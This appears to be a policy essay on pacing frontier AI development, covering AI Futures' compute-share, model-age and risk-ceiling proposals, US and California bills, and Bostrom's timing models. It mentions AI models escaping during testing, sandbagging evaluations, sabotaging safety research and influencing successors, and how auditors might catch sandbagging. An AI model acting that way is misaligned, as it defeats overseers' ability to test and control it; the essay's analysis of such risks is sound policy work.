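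Earlier appeals asked for more. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major lab paused. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Most prominent supporters of both appeals worked outside the leading labs, while the 2026 statement came from people whose own work a slowdown would affect.

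### Building, releasing and using a model

Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computers. A rule on use would punish anyone who attacked a hospital with it. A rule on release would stop the company from selling it until it had passed certain tests. Under either rule, the company could still build the model and use it internally, whereas a pacing rule would affect when the company could build it.

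This matters because AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, and the public may not have access to the best ones. A model could therefore speed up the development of its successor, or cause an accident, before any rule on release applied to it. The OpenAI models that escaped were still being tested, so a rule that took effect only when a model was sold would have come too late. Stronger containment would have been the most direct remedy.

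A speed limit regulates use, and medicine approval mainly regulates release. Pacing would act earlier, on development. Restricting release can also slow development, though, because a company that has to wait two years to sell a model has less money and less reason to build the next one.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed four ways for the US government to pace AI development. The proposals are tentative and took about a week to work out. The first two rely on the fact that companies need computing power (compute) both to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers (inference). AI Futures would start with the simplest option, move to the second or third, and work towards the fourth.

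### A temporary pause

The first option is to stop companies from improving their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The government could do this by requiring them to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies could keep earning money from existing models but would have no compute to train new ones.

Auditors would check how each company used its compute. AI Futures thinks the US government could impose such a pause on training almost immediately, because "no training" is easier to enforce than "a little training".

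During a pause, a company could still generate training data to use afterward and keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. A complete pause would also leave no compute for safety research, and exempting that research would require someone to decide what counted. AI Futures therefore sees a pause as a stopgap while the government sets up something better. A pause that also stopped safety research would be a poor use of the time by the standard of the heart-stent trials.

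### Minimum shares of compute

The second option would require each company to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 to make its models more capable.

Auditors with a senior employee's access would check that the customers were real. They would also need to look for ways around the rule, and AI Futures would ban two of these. A company could sell computing time to another firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data back, or it could train new models on records of what its customers did.

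The safety share is harder to enforce, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. AI Futures would require companies to publish the code and results, which avoids having to separate the two. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could also use.

But publication would also discourage some useful research. A company might not test safety methods on its real production code if the code would then become public. AI Futures suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, letting auditors approve some secrecy, and raising the share to 25 percent once the system works. It assumes that even then, the published research would advance capabilities as much as giving companies another 5 percent of their compute for capabilities research.

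A fixed share also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. Suppose a rule cuts the share of compute a company can use to improve its models from 50 percent to 5 percent, while the company's total compute triples every year. After about two years, it would have as much compute for this work as it had before the rule. The government would have to keep adjusting the shares, and AI Futures wants it to measure capabilities directly to know when. It could use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with private tests that companies can't prepare for.

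Companies might respond by training their models to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared.

A more basic problem is that a constant share adds most of its extra time early, when models are relatively weak. AI Futures would rather have that time later, when the danger would be greater and AI systems would be better at helping with safety research.

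### Older models for AI research

The third option would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. In December, for example, the company's researchers could use only models finished by March, although customers could use newer ones.

Auditors would check each model's age, which is easy, and whether it was doing AI research, which is harder. Fixing a bug in a company's billing system is clearly not AI research, but fixing one in software used for both billing and experiments might be. AI Futures would like to exempt safety research and testing, but might drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

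The rule has the advantage of adjusting to how fast models improve. It would barely slow research if models improve slowly, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one, but it would slow research a lot if they improve very quickly. People who doubt that AI will start improving itself rapidly therefore have less reason to object. Compared with minimum shares of compute, the rule would allow faster progress while models are weaker and force slower progress once they are stronger.

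It would also delay the moment when a highly capable model could sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its goals. Because companies could release a model before using it for their own research, the public would have more time to find out what it could do.

### A ceiling on risk

The fourth option would limit the danger directly, whereas the first three limit things that contribute to it. The government would appoint several independent groups of assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each group would estimate the chance that the company's work over some future period would lead to a catastrophe such as an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to keep the average of these estimates below a maximum set by the government.

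A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence that doing so was safe. It would also have a reason to take precautions that a simple slowdown doesn't reward, such as choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much compute, or withdrawing a model that staff caught trying to influence its successor. AI Futures considers this the best option if the government does it well.

To show how a ceiling might work, AI Futures assumes that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. It also assumes that a full-speed race would carry a 75 percent chance of AI taking over irreversibly, and that the ceiling would cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. Nobody has measured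 any of these numbers, and AI Futures says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to control.

The monthly limit also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, the total risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60 percent, and each company's monthly limit would have to be below 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. A regulator would therefore need to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, because a company could otherwise comply by spreading the same risk over more months.

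Even a 1 percent monthly risk is extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries. The FAA allows an aircraft at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A 1 percent monthly risk is nearly 14,000 times higher per hour, and the failure could kill everyone. AI Futures defends the figure by arguing that getting the risk even that low might be extremely difficult.

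This option's biggest weakness is that it depends on judgement. An auditor can count chips, but two honest assessors might put the risk from the same company at 0.1 percent and 5 percent, with no accident record to show who is closer. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A government could also pressure them to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a rule that gave every company the same share of compute. And a company trying to stay under next month's ceiling might neglect safety research that takes years to produce results.

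### When would pacing begin?

AI Futures is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. In August, its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether strict pacing was already worthwhile, but all supported trying a moderate version immediately, such as by requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to published safety research.

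Starting early would let auditors make their first mistakes while the stakes were lower. It would also avoid waiting for people to agree that AI has reached the milestone, which may not happen until AI has already passed a more dangerous one. The main drawback is that early pacing mostly delays the milestone and does less to slow what comes after it. If most of the risk comes after the milestone, much of the delay would come too early.

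### The bills in Congress

No American law yet limits how fast AI capabilities may grow. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, companies' safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress has been slower. In September, the Senate had three proposals and no timetable for a vote on any of them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that had appeared by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government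 block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

| Proposal | Main approach | Could it limit how fast capabilities grow? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Only indirectly, by delaying release |
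| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and liability for harm to others | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The office could also limit what goes into developing a model, presumably including compute, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also have evaluators test models that a company uses only internally before the company puts them to work.

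But the office could choose whether to use these powers, and the bill doesn't set a speed itself. A cautious official might impose strict limits, and the next one might impose none. Most of the measures also wouldn't start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Developers replace their models every few months, so they could release several generations before the office limited anything.

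The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy argues that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. People can accept this argument for testing before release without wanting slower development.

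A smaller bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, the bill would have federal evaluators track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own and let them ask companies how much of that work humans review. It wouldn't limit anything, but the government would need this information to enforce a limit. The bill is therefore arguably closer to what the signatories asked for than an immediate slowdown would be.

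The White House has also moved towards oversight, despite Trump's opposition to regulation. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises the administration's current approach to new models. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given the leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors would not pace development by themselves, but having experienced ones already in place would make all of AI Futures' options easier to enforce.

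### California's speed limits

The proposal most like the AI Futures plan is a California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026 with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill's limits as "speed limits".

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would cap the share of compute that companies could spend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others. The cap resembles AI Futures' second option, and the waiting period its third. California's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Companies would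 publish monthly reports on how they divided their compute between safety and capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

Quarterly reviews would make the limits easy to correct, which was one of the strengths of road speed limits. The cap may be harder to enforce than AI Futures' version, because an evaluator would have to decide which work counted as self-improvement and which as safety. AI Futures tried to avoid that judgement by making companies serve customers and publish their safety research. Becker says the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but has not named them. A lab in sixth place would not be restricted by the bill until it reached the top five.

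The bill has some political support. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November that included a power to cap recursive self-improvement, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Lawmakers say their wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

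### From no slowdown to a full ban

Some people oppose any slowdown in AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that any slowdown would lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Others, including supporters of permissionless innovation, object mainly to giving the government control. Many also argue that an American slowdown would let China take the lead.

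A more moderate position is to regulate AI without slowing it. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, argues in an article mentioned by Hashim and colleagues that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Rules on testing, security and incident reporting could fit this view if companies could comply without much delay to their research.

People at the other end of the debate think pacing is far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned about AI risk for many years, argued in a 2025 book that anyone who built superintelligence with current methods would cause human extinction. They want an international ban, and suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If they are right that nobody knows how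 to make such a system safe, an extra year would help only if researchers solved the problem in that year.

Someone who accepts the example figures from AI Futures could support pacing because it cuts the chance of a takeover by 35 percentage points, or reject it because the remaining 40 percent chance is intolerable. Someone who thinks the full-speed risk is only 1 percent would expect the same proportional cut to remove about half a percentage point, and might worry more about delaying useful inventions. Supporters of a ban would have to show that governments could enforce it everywhere, since a ban that held only in some countries would leave much of the risk in place.

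## How many lives could slower AI cost or save?

Slowing AI development could delay cures, and people would die waiting for them. It could also lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Nobody has data on the size of either effect, but we can calculate how large one would have to be to cancel the other.

### The break-even

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The delay cost of a pacing rule is then

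deaths a year × share that advanced AI would prevent × years of delay

If advanced AI would halve the number of deaths each year, delaying it by a year would result in 31 million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so cutting the chance of extinction by 0.38 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average. A year's delay would therefore save lives on net if it lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9.5 percent, but not if it lowered the risk only to 9.8 percent.

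| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that breaks even |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.008 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| 90% | 56 million | 0.68 points |

A two-year delay doubles the figures in both of the right-hand columns.

The death toll from a delay depends less than one might expect on how quickly AI's benefits would build up. Suppose AI would take 20 years to halve deaths, with steady progress along the way. A one-year delay would push the whole process back by a year and still lead to 31 million additional deaths, spread over 20 years instead of one. The total would be smaller only if other research produced some of the same cures in the meantime.

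In the AI Futures example from the previous section, pacing cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to 40 percent. A takeover might not kill everyone, but even if it killed only half of humanity on average, the cut would be equivalent to lowering extinction risk by 17.5 points, enough to offset more than 40 years of delay. If the extinction risk at full speed is 1 percent, the same proportional cut offsets only about 15 months of delay.

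Counting life-years instead of lives changes the result again. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill people of every age. If each person AI saved from death lived ten more years, and the average person would lose 40 years to extinction, the break-even for a year's delay would fall from 0.38 points to 0.09. But if AI would also stop people from ageing, each person it saved would gain centuries, and everyone else would lose as many in an extinction. The break-even would then rise back to between 0.4 and 0.8 points.

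### How soon could AI save lives?

Someone has to discover a medicine, test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. AI can speed up discovery a lot, but a trial still has to follow patients long enough to see what happens to them. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026 it gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage of testing before approval. Its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

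Slow trials don't automatically make a slowdown in AI cheaper. If AI discovers a drug a year later and the trials take six years either way, patients still get the drug a year late. The delay matters less when something other than discovery is the bottleneck. For example, if AI finds 100 promising drugs a year and hospitals have room to test only 20, there will soon be a long queue, and a year without new discoveries will mostly shorten it. (It would still do some harm, because the best 20 drugs out of 200 are probably better than the best 20 out of 100.)

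New treatments also take time to reach patients after approval, as the slow spread of blood-pressure drugs showed. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach people worldwide.

Pacing the most advanced models also wouldn't stop anyone from using existing ones. Under the simplest AI Futures option, companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers, so computing power might even get cheaper for drug developers during a pause. Rentosertib already exists, and a pause would hardly affect its trial. A pause would therefore delay only the benefits that need a model nobody has built yet.

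If existing models could eventually prevent 5 percent of deaths and later models another 45 percent, delaying the later models by a year would result in 28 million more deaths. If the percentages were reversed, the delay would result in 3 million more deaths, and a 0.04 percentage point cut in extinction risk would offset them. The split in preventable deaths between existing and later models is one of the most important unknowns in the estimate, and one of the few that researchers could narrow down fairly soon, by studying how today's models affect medicine.

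### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a fatal illness, and thinks it is a mistake to compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a high chance of dying on the operating table, because they are also likely to die without the operation. Bostrom argues that without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within a few decades.

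In his paper, he takes a person-affecting view, meaning he judges outcomes only by how they affect people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work.

The first model has only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching then increases people's expected years of life, adjusted for quality, if

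risk of extinction < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. It is this high because even a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people already expect.

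The case for accepting a very high risk depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure, which assumes that superintelligence would stop people from ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent. If it added two years, the threshold would be below 5 percent. A better quality of life also raises the threshold. In the 20-year case, doubling the quality of life would raise it from 33 percent to 67 percent.

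Unequal access would lower the threshold but leave it high. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77 percent. The average doesn't show that nine people in ten would then be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Governments and companies could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's second model, some people die during each year of waiting, but the risk of extinction falls. Roughly speaking, it is worth waiting another year as long as the risk falls by more than the share of people who will die that year. The best wait in years is

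*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which it declines. If the risk falls by a fifth each year, *r* is −ln(0.8), or 0.223.

Suppose launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. The expression in square brackets is then 0.5 × 0.248 / 0.0243, or about 5.1. Its natural logarithm is 1.63, and dividing by 0.223 gives a wait of 7.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to 9.8 percent. The table compares this wait with others.

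| Wait | Today's people still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 3 years | 93% | 26% | 969 |
| 7.3 years | 83% | 9.8% | 1,059 |
| 12 years | 74% | 3.4% | 1,012 |
| 20 years | 61% | 0.6% | 860 |

In this example, waiting too long is a much smaller mistake than not waiting at all, because a delay has to last about 29 years before it does worse than an immediate launch. So someone who believes the risk is high and falling quickly should want a substantial delay, even if they ignore future generations.

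The result fits Bostrom's own table. With the same 50 percent starting risk, it gives a wait of 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year and 3.9 years if it halves every year. (The table has one apparent misprint, which a reader pointed out under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. With a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

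The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a wait. In the model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, regardless of age, which produces the right life expectancy but far too many deaths in the early years. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would be 205 million deaths a year instead of the actual 62 million. Using the actual death rate raises the best wait in the example from about seven years to almost 13 and lowers the risk at launch to about 3 percent. The right answer is somewhere in between, but probably closer to 13, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

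The best wait also depends on how long a person has left to live. By the formula, someone with five years left should want to wait about three months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nine years. Bostrom adds that policies giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because sick and poor people tend to have less to lose and less time left.

### How fragile are the results?

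Some of the model's results change completely with small changes to its assumptions. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately again. And if extra years matter less to people who already expect many of them, the best wait is 4.4 years.

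When safety progress is faster, the length of the wait depends less on the other assumptions. With a 50 percent risk that halves every year, the same four sets of assumptions all give waits of between three and four years. The speed of safety progress therefore matters more than most of the philosophical assumptions, but the model can't be used to estimate it.

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety progress speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, then 5 percent and eventually 2 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the rate drops to 5 percent. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely.

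In several scenarios where superintelligence is still years away, the best policy under the model is even to speed up its development. This supports slowing AI down later rather than today. AI Futures also wants most of the delay to come late, though it would start with moderate limits now.

But the advice comes from a model in which catastrophe can happen only at launch. If a superintelligent system could escape during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July, racing to build one to study it would carry much of the risk that the pause was meant to avoid.

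Safety tests help somewhat in the model. The tests are weak by assumption, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by almost two years and lowers the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. Better tests would presumably help more. That fits the earlier evidence from heart stents that a delay does more good when people learn from it.

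Progress in ordinary medicine reduces what people lose by waiting for superintelligence. If death rates fell to the 1,400-year level before anyone launched it, the best pause in the 1.3-year scenario would lengthen to 6.3 years. Death rates won't fall that far soon, but smaller improvements, including any that come from existing AI models, also reduce the loss from waiting.

### Who agreed to the operation?

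In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a reckless policy look reasonable. He objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today and mostly measures how long and how well they live, not what they want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also points out that the paper doesn't mention consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

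Bostrom writes that his paper's analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this kind of disclaimer a "deniability clause", because it lets the author disown the conclusion while others act on it.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objects that ordinary people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth working out separately. He also argues that people's concern for their children is roughly offset by their love for their parents and grandparents, who would gain from an earlier launch.

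Philosophers often work out what follows from a narrow view, and it is fair to do so. The surgery comparison is harder to defend, because a heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would risk the lives of 8.2 billion people, many of whom had refused.

Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. Another commenter in the same discussion reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. In the worked example above, the same sacrifice would extend the wait from seven years to about 15 and cut the risk at launch from 9.8 percent to 1.7 percent. People who made this sacrifice would still expect to live more than 950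 years, if the model's other assumptions hold.

### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

Suppose a government could extend the lives of a random 3 percent of people to 1,400 years by killing the other 97 percent. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, but it would raise expected lifespan from 40 years to 42, the same increase as from an immediate AI launch with a 97 percent risk of extinction. Anyone who judged policies only by average life expectancy would have to approve both.

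The launch is worse in one respect. The massacre would leave about 246 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody. Other things being equal, anyone who cares even slightly about whether humanity continues should therefore prefer the massacre.

One could object to the comparison because killing people to get a benefit seems worse than taking a risk in the hope that everyone survives, and because the massacre guarantees an extremely unequal result. Bostrom's later models also allow less risk than the simple threshold. When sooner years count for more and each extra year adds less value, the best choice at an 80 percent risk that isn't falling is never to launch. But at a 50 percent risk that isn't falling, the best choice is still to launch immediately, so the thought experiment applies to these models too, with half of humanity dying instead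 of 97 percent.

So the 97 percent figure is a fact about averages, and it doesn't establish what risk anyone should impose on others. The smaller claim behind it, that some people will die for lack of superintelligence, is easier to defend, and an honest estimate has to include those deaths.

### Is delaying a cure a harm?

Some opponents of regulation say a government that delays a cure harms the patients who die waiting. If an official held a surgeon at gunpoint while a patient died, we would blame the official. Others reply that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure doesn't harm anyone, because nobody has a right to another person's discoveries. On this view, the government fails to save patients from the disease that kills them, but doesn't harm them.

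A pacing rule is more like the official than the retiring scientist, because it stops people who want to continue. But the surgeon in the example endangers only the patient. If the operation might also blow up the hospital, the official would have a good reason to stop it, and we would want to know how likely an explosion was.

The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame and who should have to prove their case, but it doesn't change the net number of lives saved. If someone dies of cancer a year before the cure arrives, that death counts the same whichever word we use.

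### Future generations

Bostrom is best known for emphasizing safety over speed. In 2003 he argued that safety matters far more if we want as many good lives as possible to exist. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the estimate at the start of this section, which counts only people alive today, the same cut is worth a delay of less than three years.

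The two positions are compatible. Under the 2003 argument, someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people need to live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper quantifies that case.

If we count every possible future person, and there could be trillions of trillions of them, even a minute reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by the 8.2 billion people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this reasoning, because it would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They also think governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

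There are many positions between the extremes. For example, counting one future generation the size of today's population, but no one after it, would halve the break-even for a year's delay to about 0.2 points.

Concern for the future can also be a reason to go faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress in general can lower the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run, because humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. But their argument is about speeding up all technology together, and they make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration adds to the danger. An AI race in which companies cut back on safety work to stay ahead could easily be one of those cases.

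### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, if AI could both speed up growth and cause extinction. In one of his models, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises incomes but has the same chance each year of killing everyone.

A simple version shows how such a model works. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

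growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life, in years of income

Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of death, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly income. The gain is 10 percent and the loss is 6 percent, so the AI should keep running. As people get richer, however, extra money benefits them less, and staying alive becomes more valuable by comparison. The planner should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of income.

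How long the AI should run depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. If every doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, the AI should run for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If each doubling improves their lives only half as much as the last, it should run for about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4.4 percent. Both assumptions are common in economics, so the model can support either taking a huge risk or being very cautious.

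Bostrom notes that when Jones assumes AI reduces ordinary deaths, the total risk worth accepting goes up a lot. A person who already has three houses may not care much about a fourth, but would probably still like another healthy decade. The prospect of medical progress is therefore a much better reason than economic growth to accept a risk from AI.

Houlden (2024) extends this work in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by adding economic growth that would happen without AI and safety progress during a pause. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. If incomes would rise anyway, AI adds less, and if a pause makes AI safer, a temporary stop no longer means giving up the benefits forever. Houlden later found an error in the code for the pause results, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

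Spending money could also reduce the risk without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 percent a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

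How much to spend on safety depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. If researchers could use the money well, it would cut the risk without making patients wait longer for cures, so safety spending should come before a slowdown. But some safety work takes time no matter how much money it gets, and a slowdown would be more useful for that work.

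## Could AI pacing backfire as earlier rules did?

The estimates in the previous section assume that pacing rules would slow AI down and that researchers would use the extra time well. Similar assumptions often failed for earlier rules. Landlords removed flats from San Francisco's rent control, and many people who could no longer crush OxyContin switched to heroin.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying useful inventions. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are. They can't all happen together, since a pause that becomes a permanent ban, for example, can't also end in a sudden burst of progress.

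### Would the work move to China?

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, a Chinese company might be the first to build dangerously capable AI. The world would then face much the same danger a little later, and the American government would have less influence over it.

In August 2026, AI Futures put the American lead at about four to eight months, and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones, both by training their models on the output of better American models, which is called distillation, and by using algorithms that Americans discovered. If Chinese companies would need 12 months to make four to eight months of progress without American help, they would move at a third to two-thirds of their current speed.

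Slowing American AI models would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese models are partly made from American ones. The comparison with drugs fails here. Heroin isn't made from OxyContin, so changing the pill did nothing to reduce the supply of heroin.

AI Futures also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government. If they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while quickly improving security could therefore give the United States a bigger lead when it matters most.

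These estimates are the judgement of a group that favours pacing, and nobody can measure how much Chinese progress depends on copying. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). At the same reduced speeds, China would close a 90-day gap in four and a half to nine months. Chinese companies might also invest more in their own research once they had less to copy.

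Even a one-year delay could be worth having. In the previous section's example, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, it would cut the risk to 40 percent. AI Futures adds that the United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. But the United States would have to notice this in time, which is difficult if the Chinese work is secret. It would also be restarting the race at the most dangerous point, with no lead left to give it time for precautions.

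Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a pause by a single leading company, which would use its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It also can't last long, because the leading companies are only months apart and it isn't clear which of them is ahead.

An agreement with China would solve much of the problem, and the two governments have started talking. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump,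 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But they left big disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

None of the announced agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. A limit would also need inspections. The two governments would have to let each other count their chips, and they are still arguing over who may buy them.

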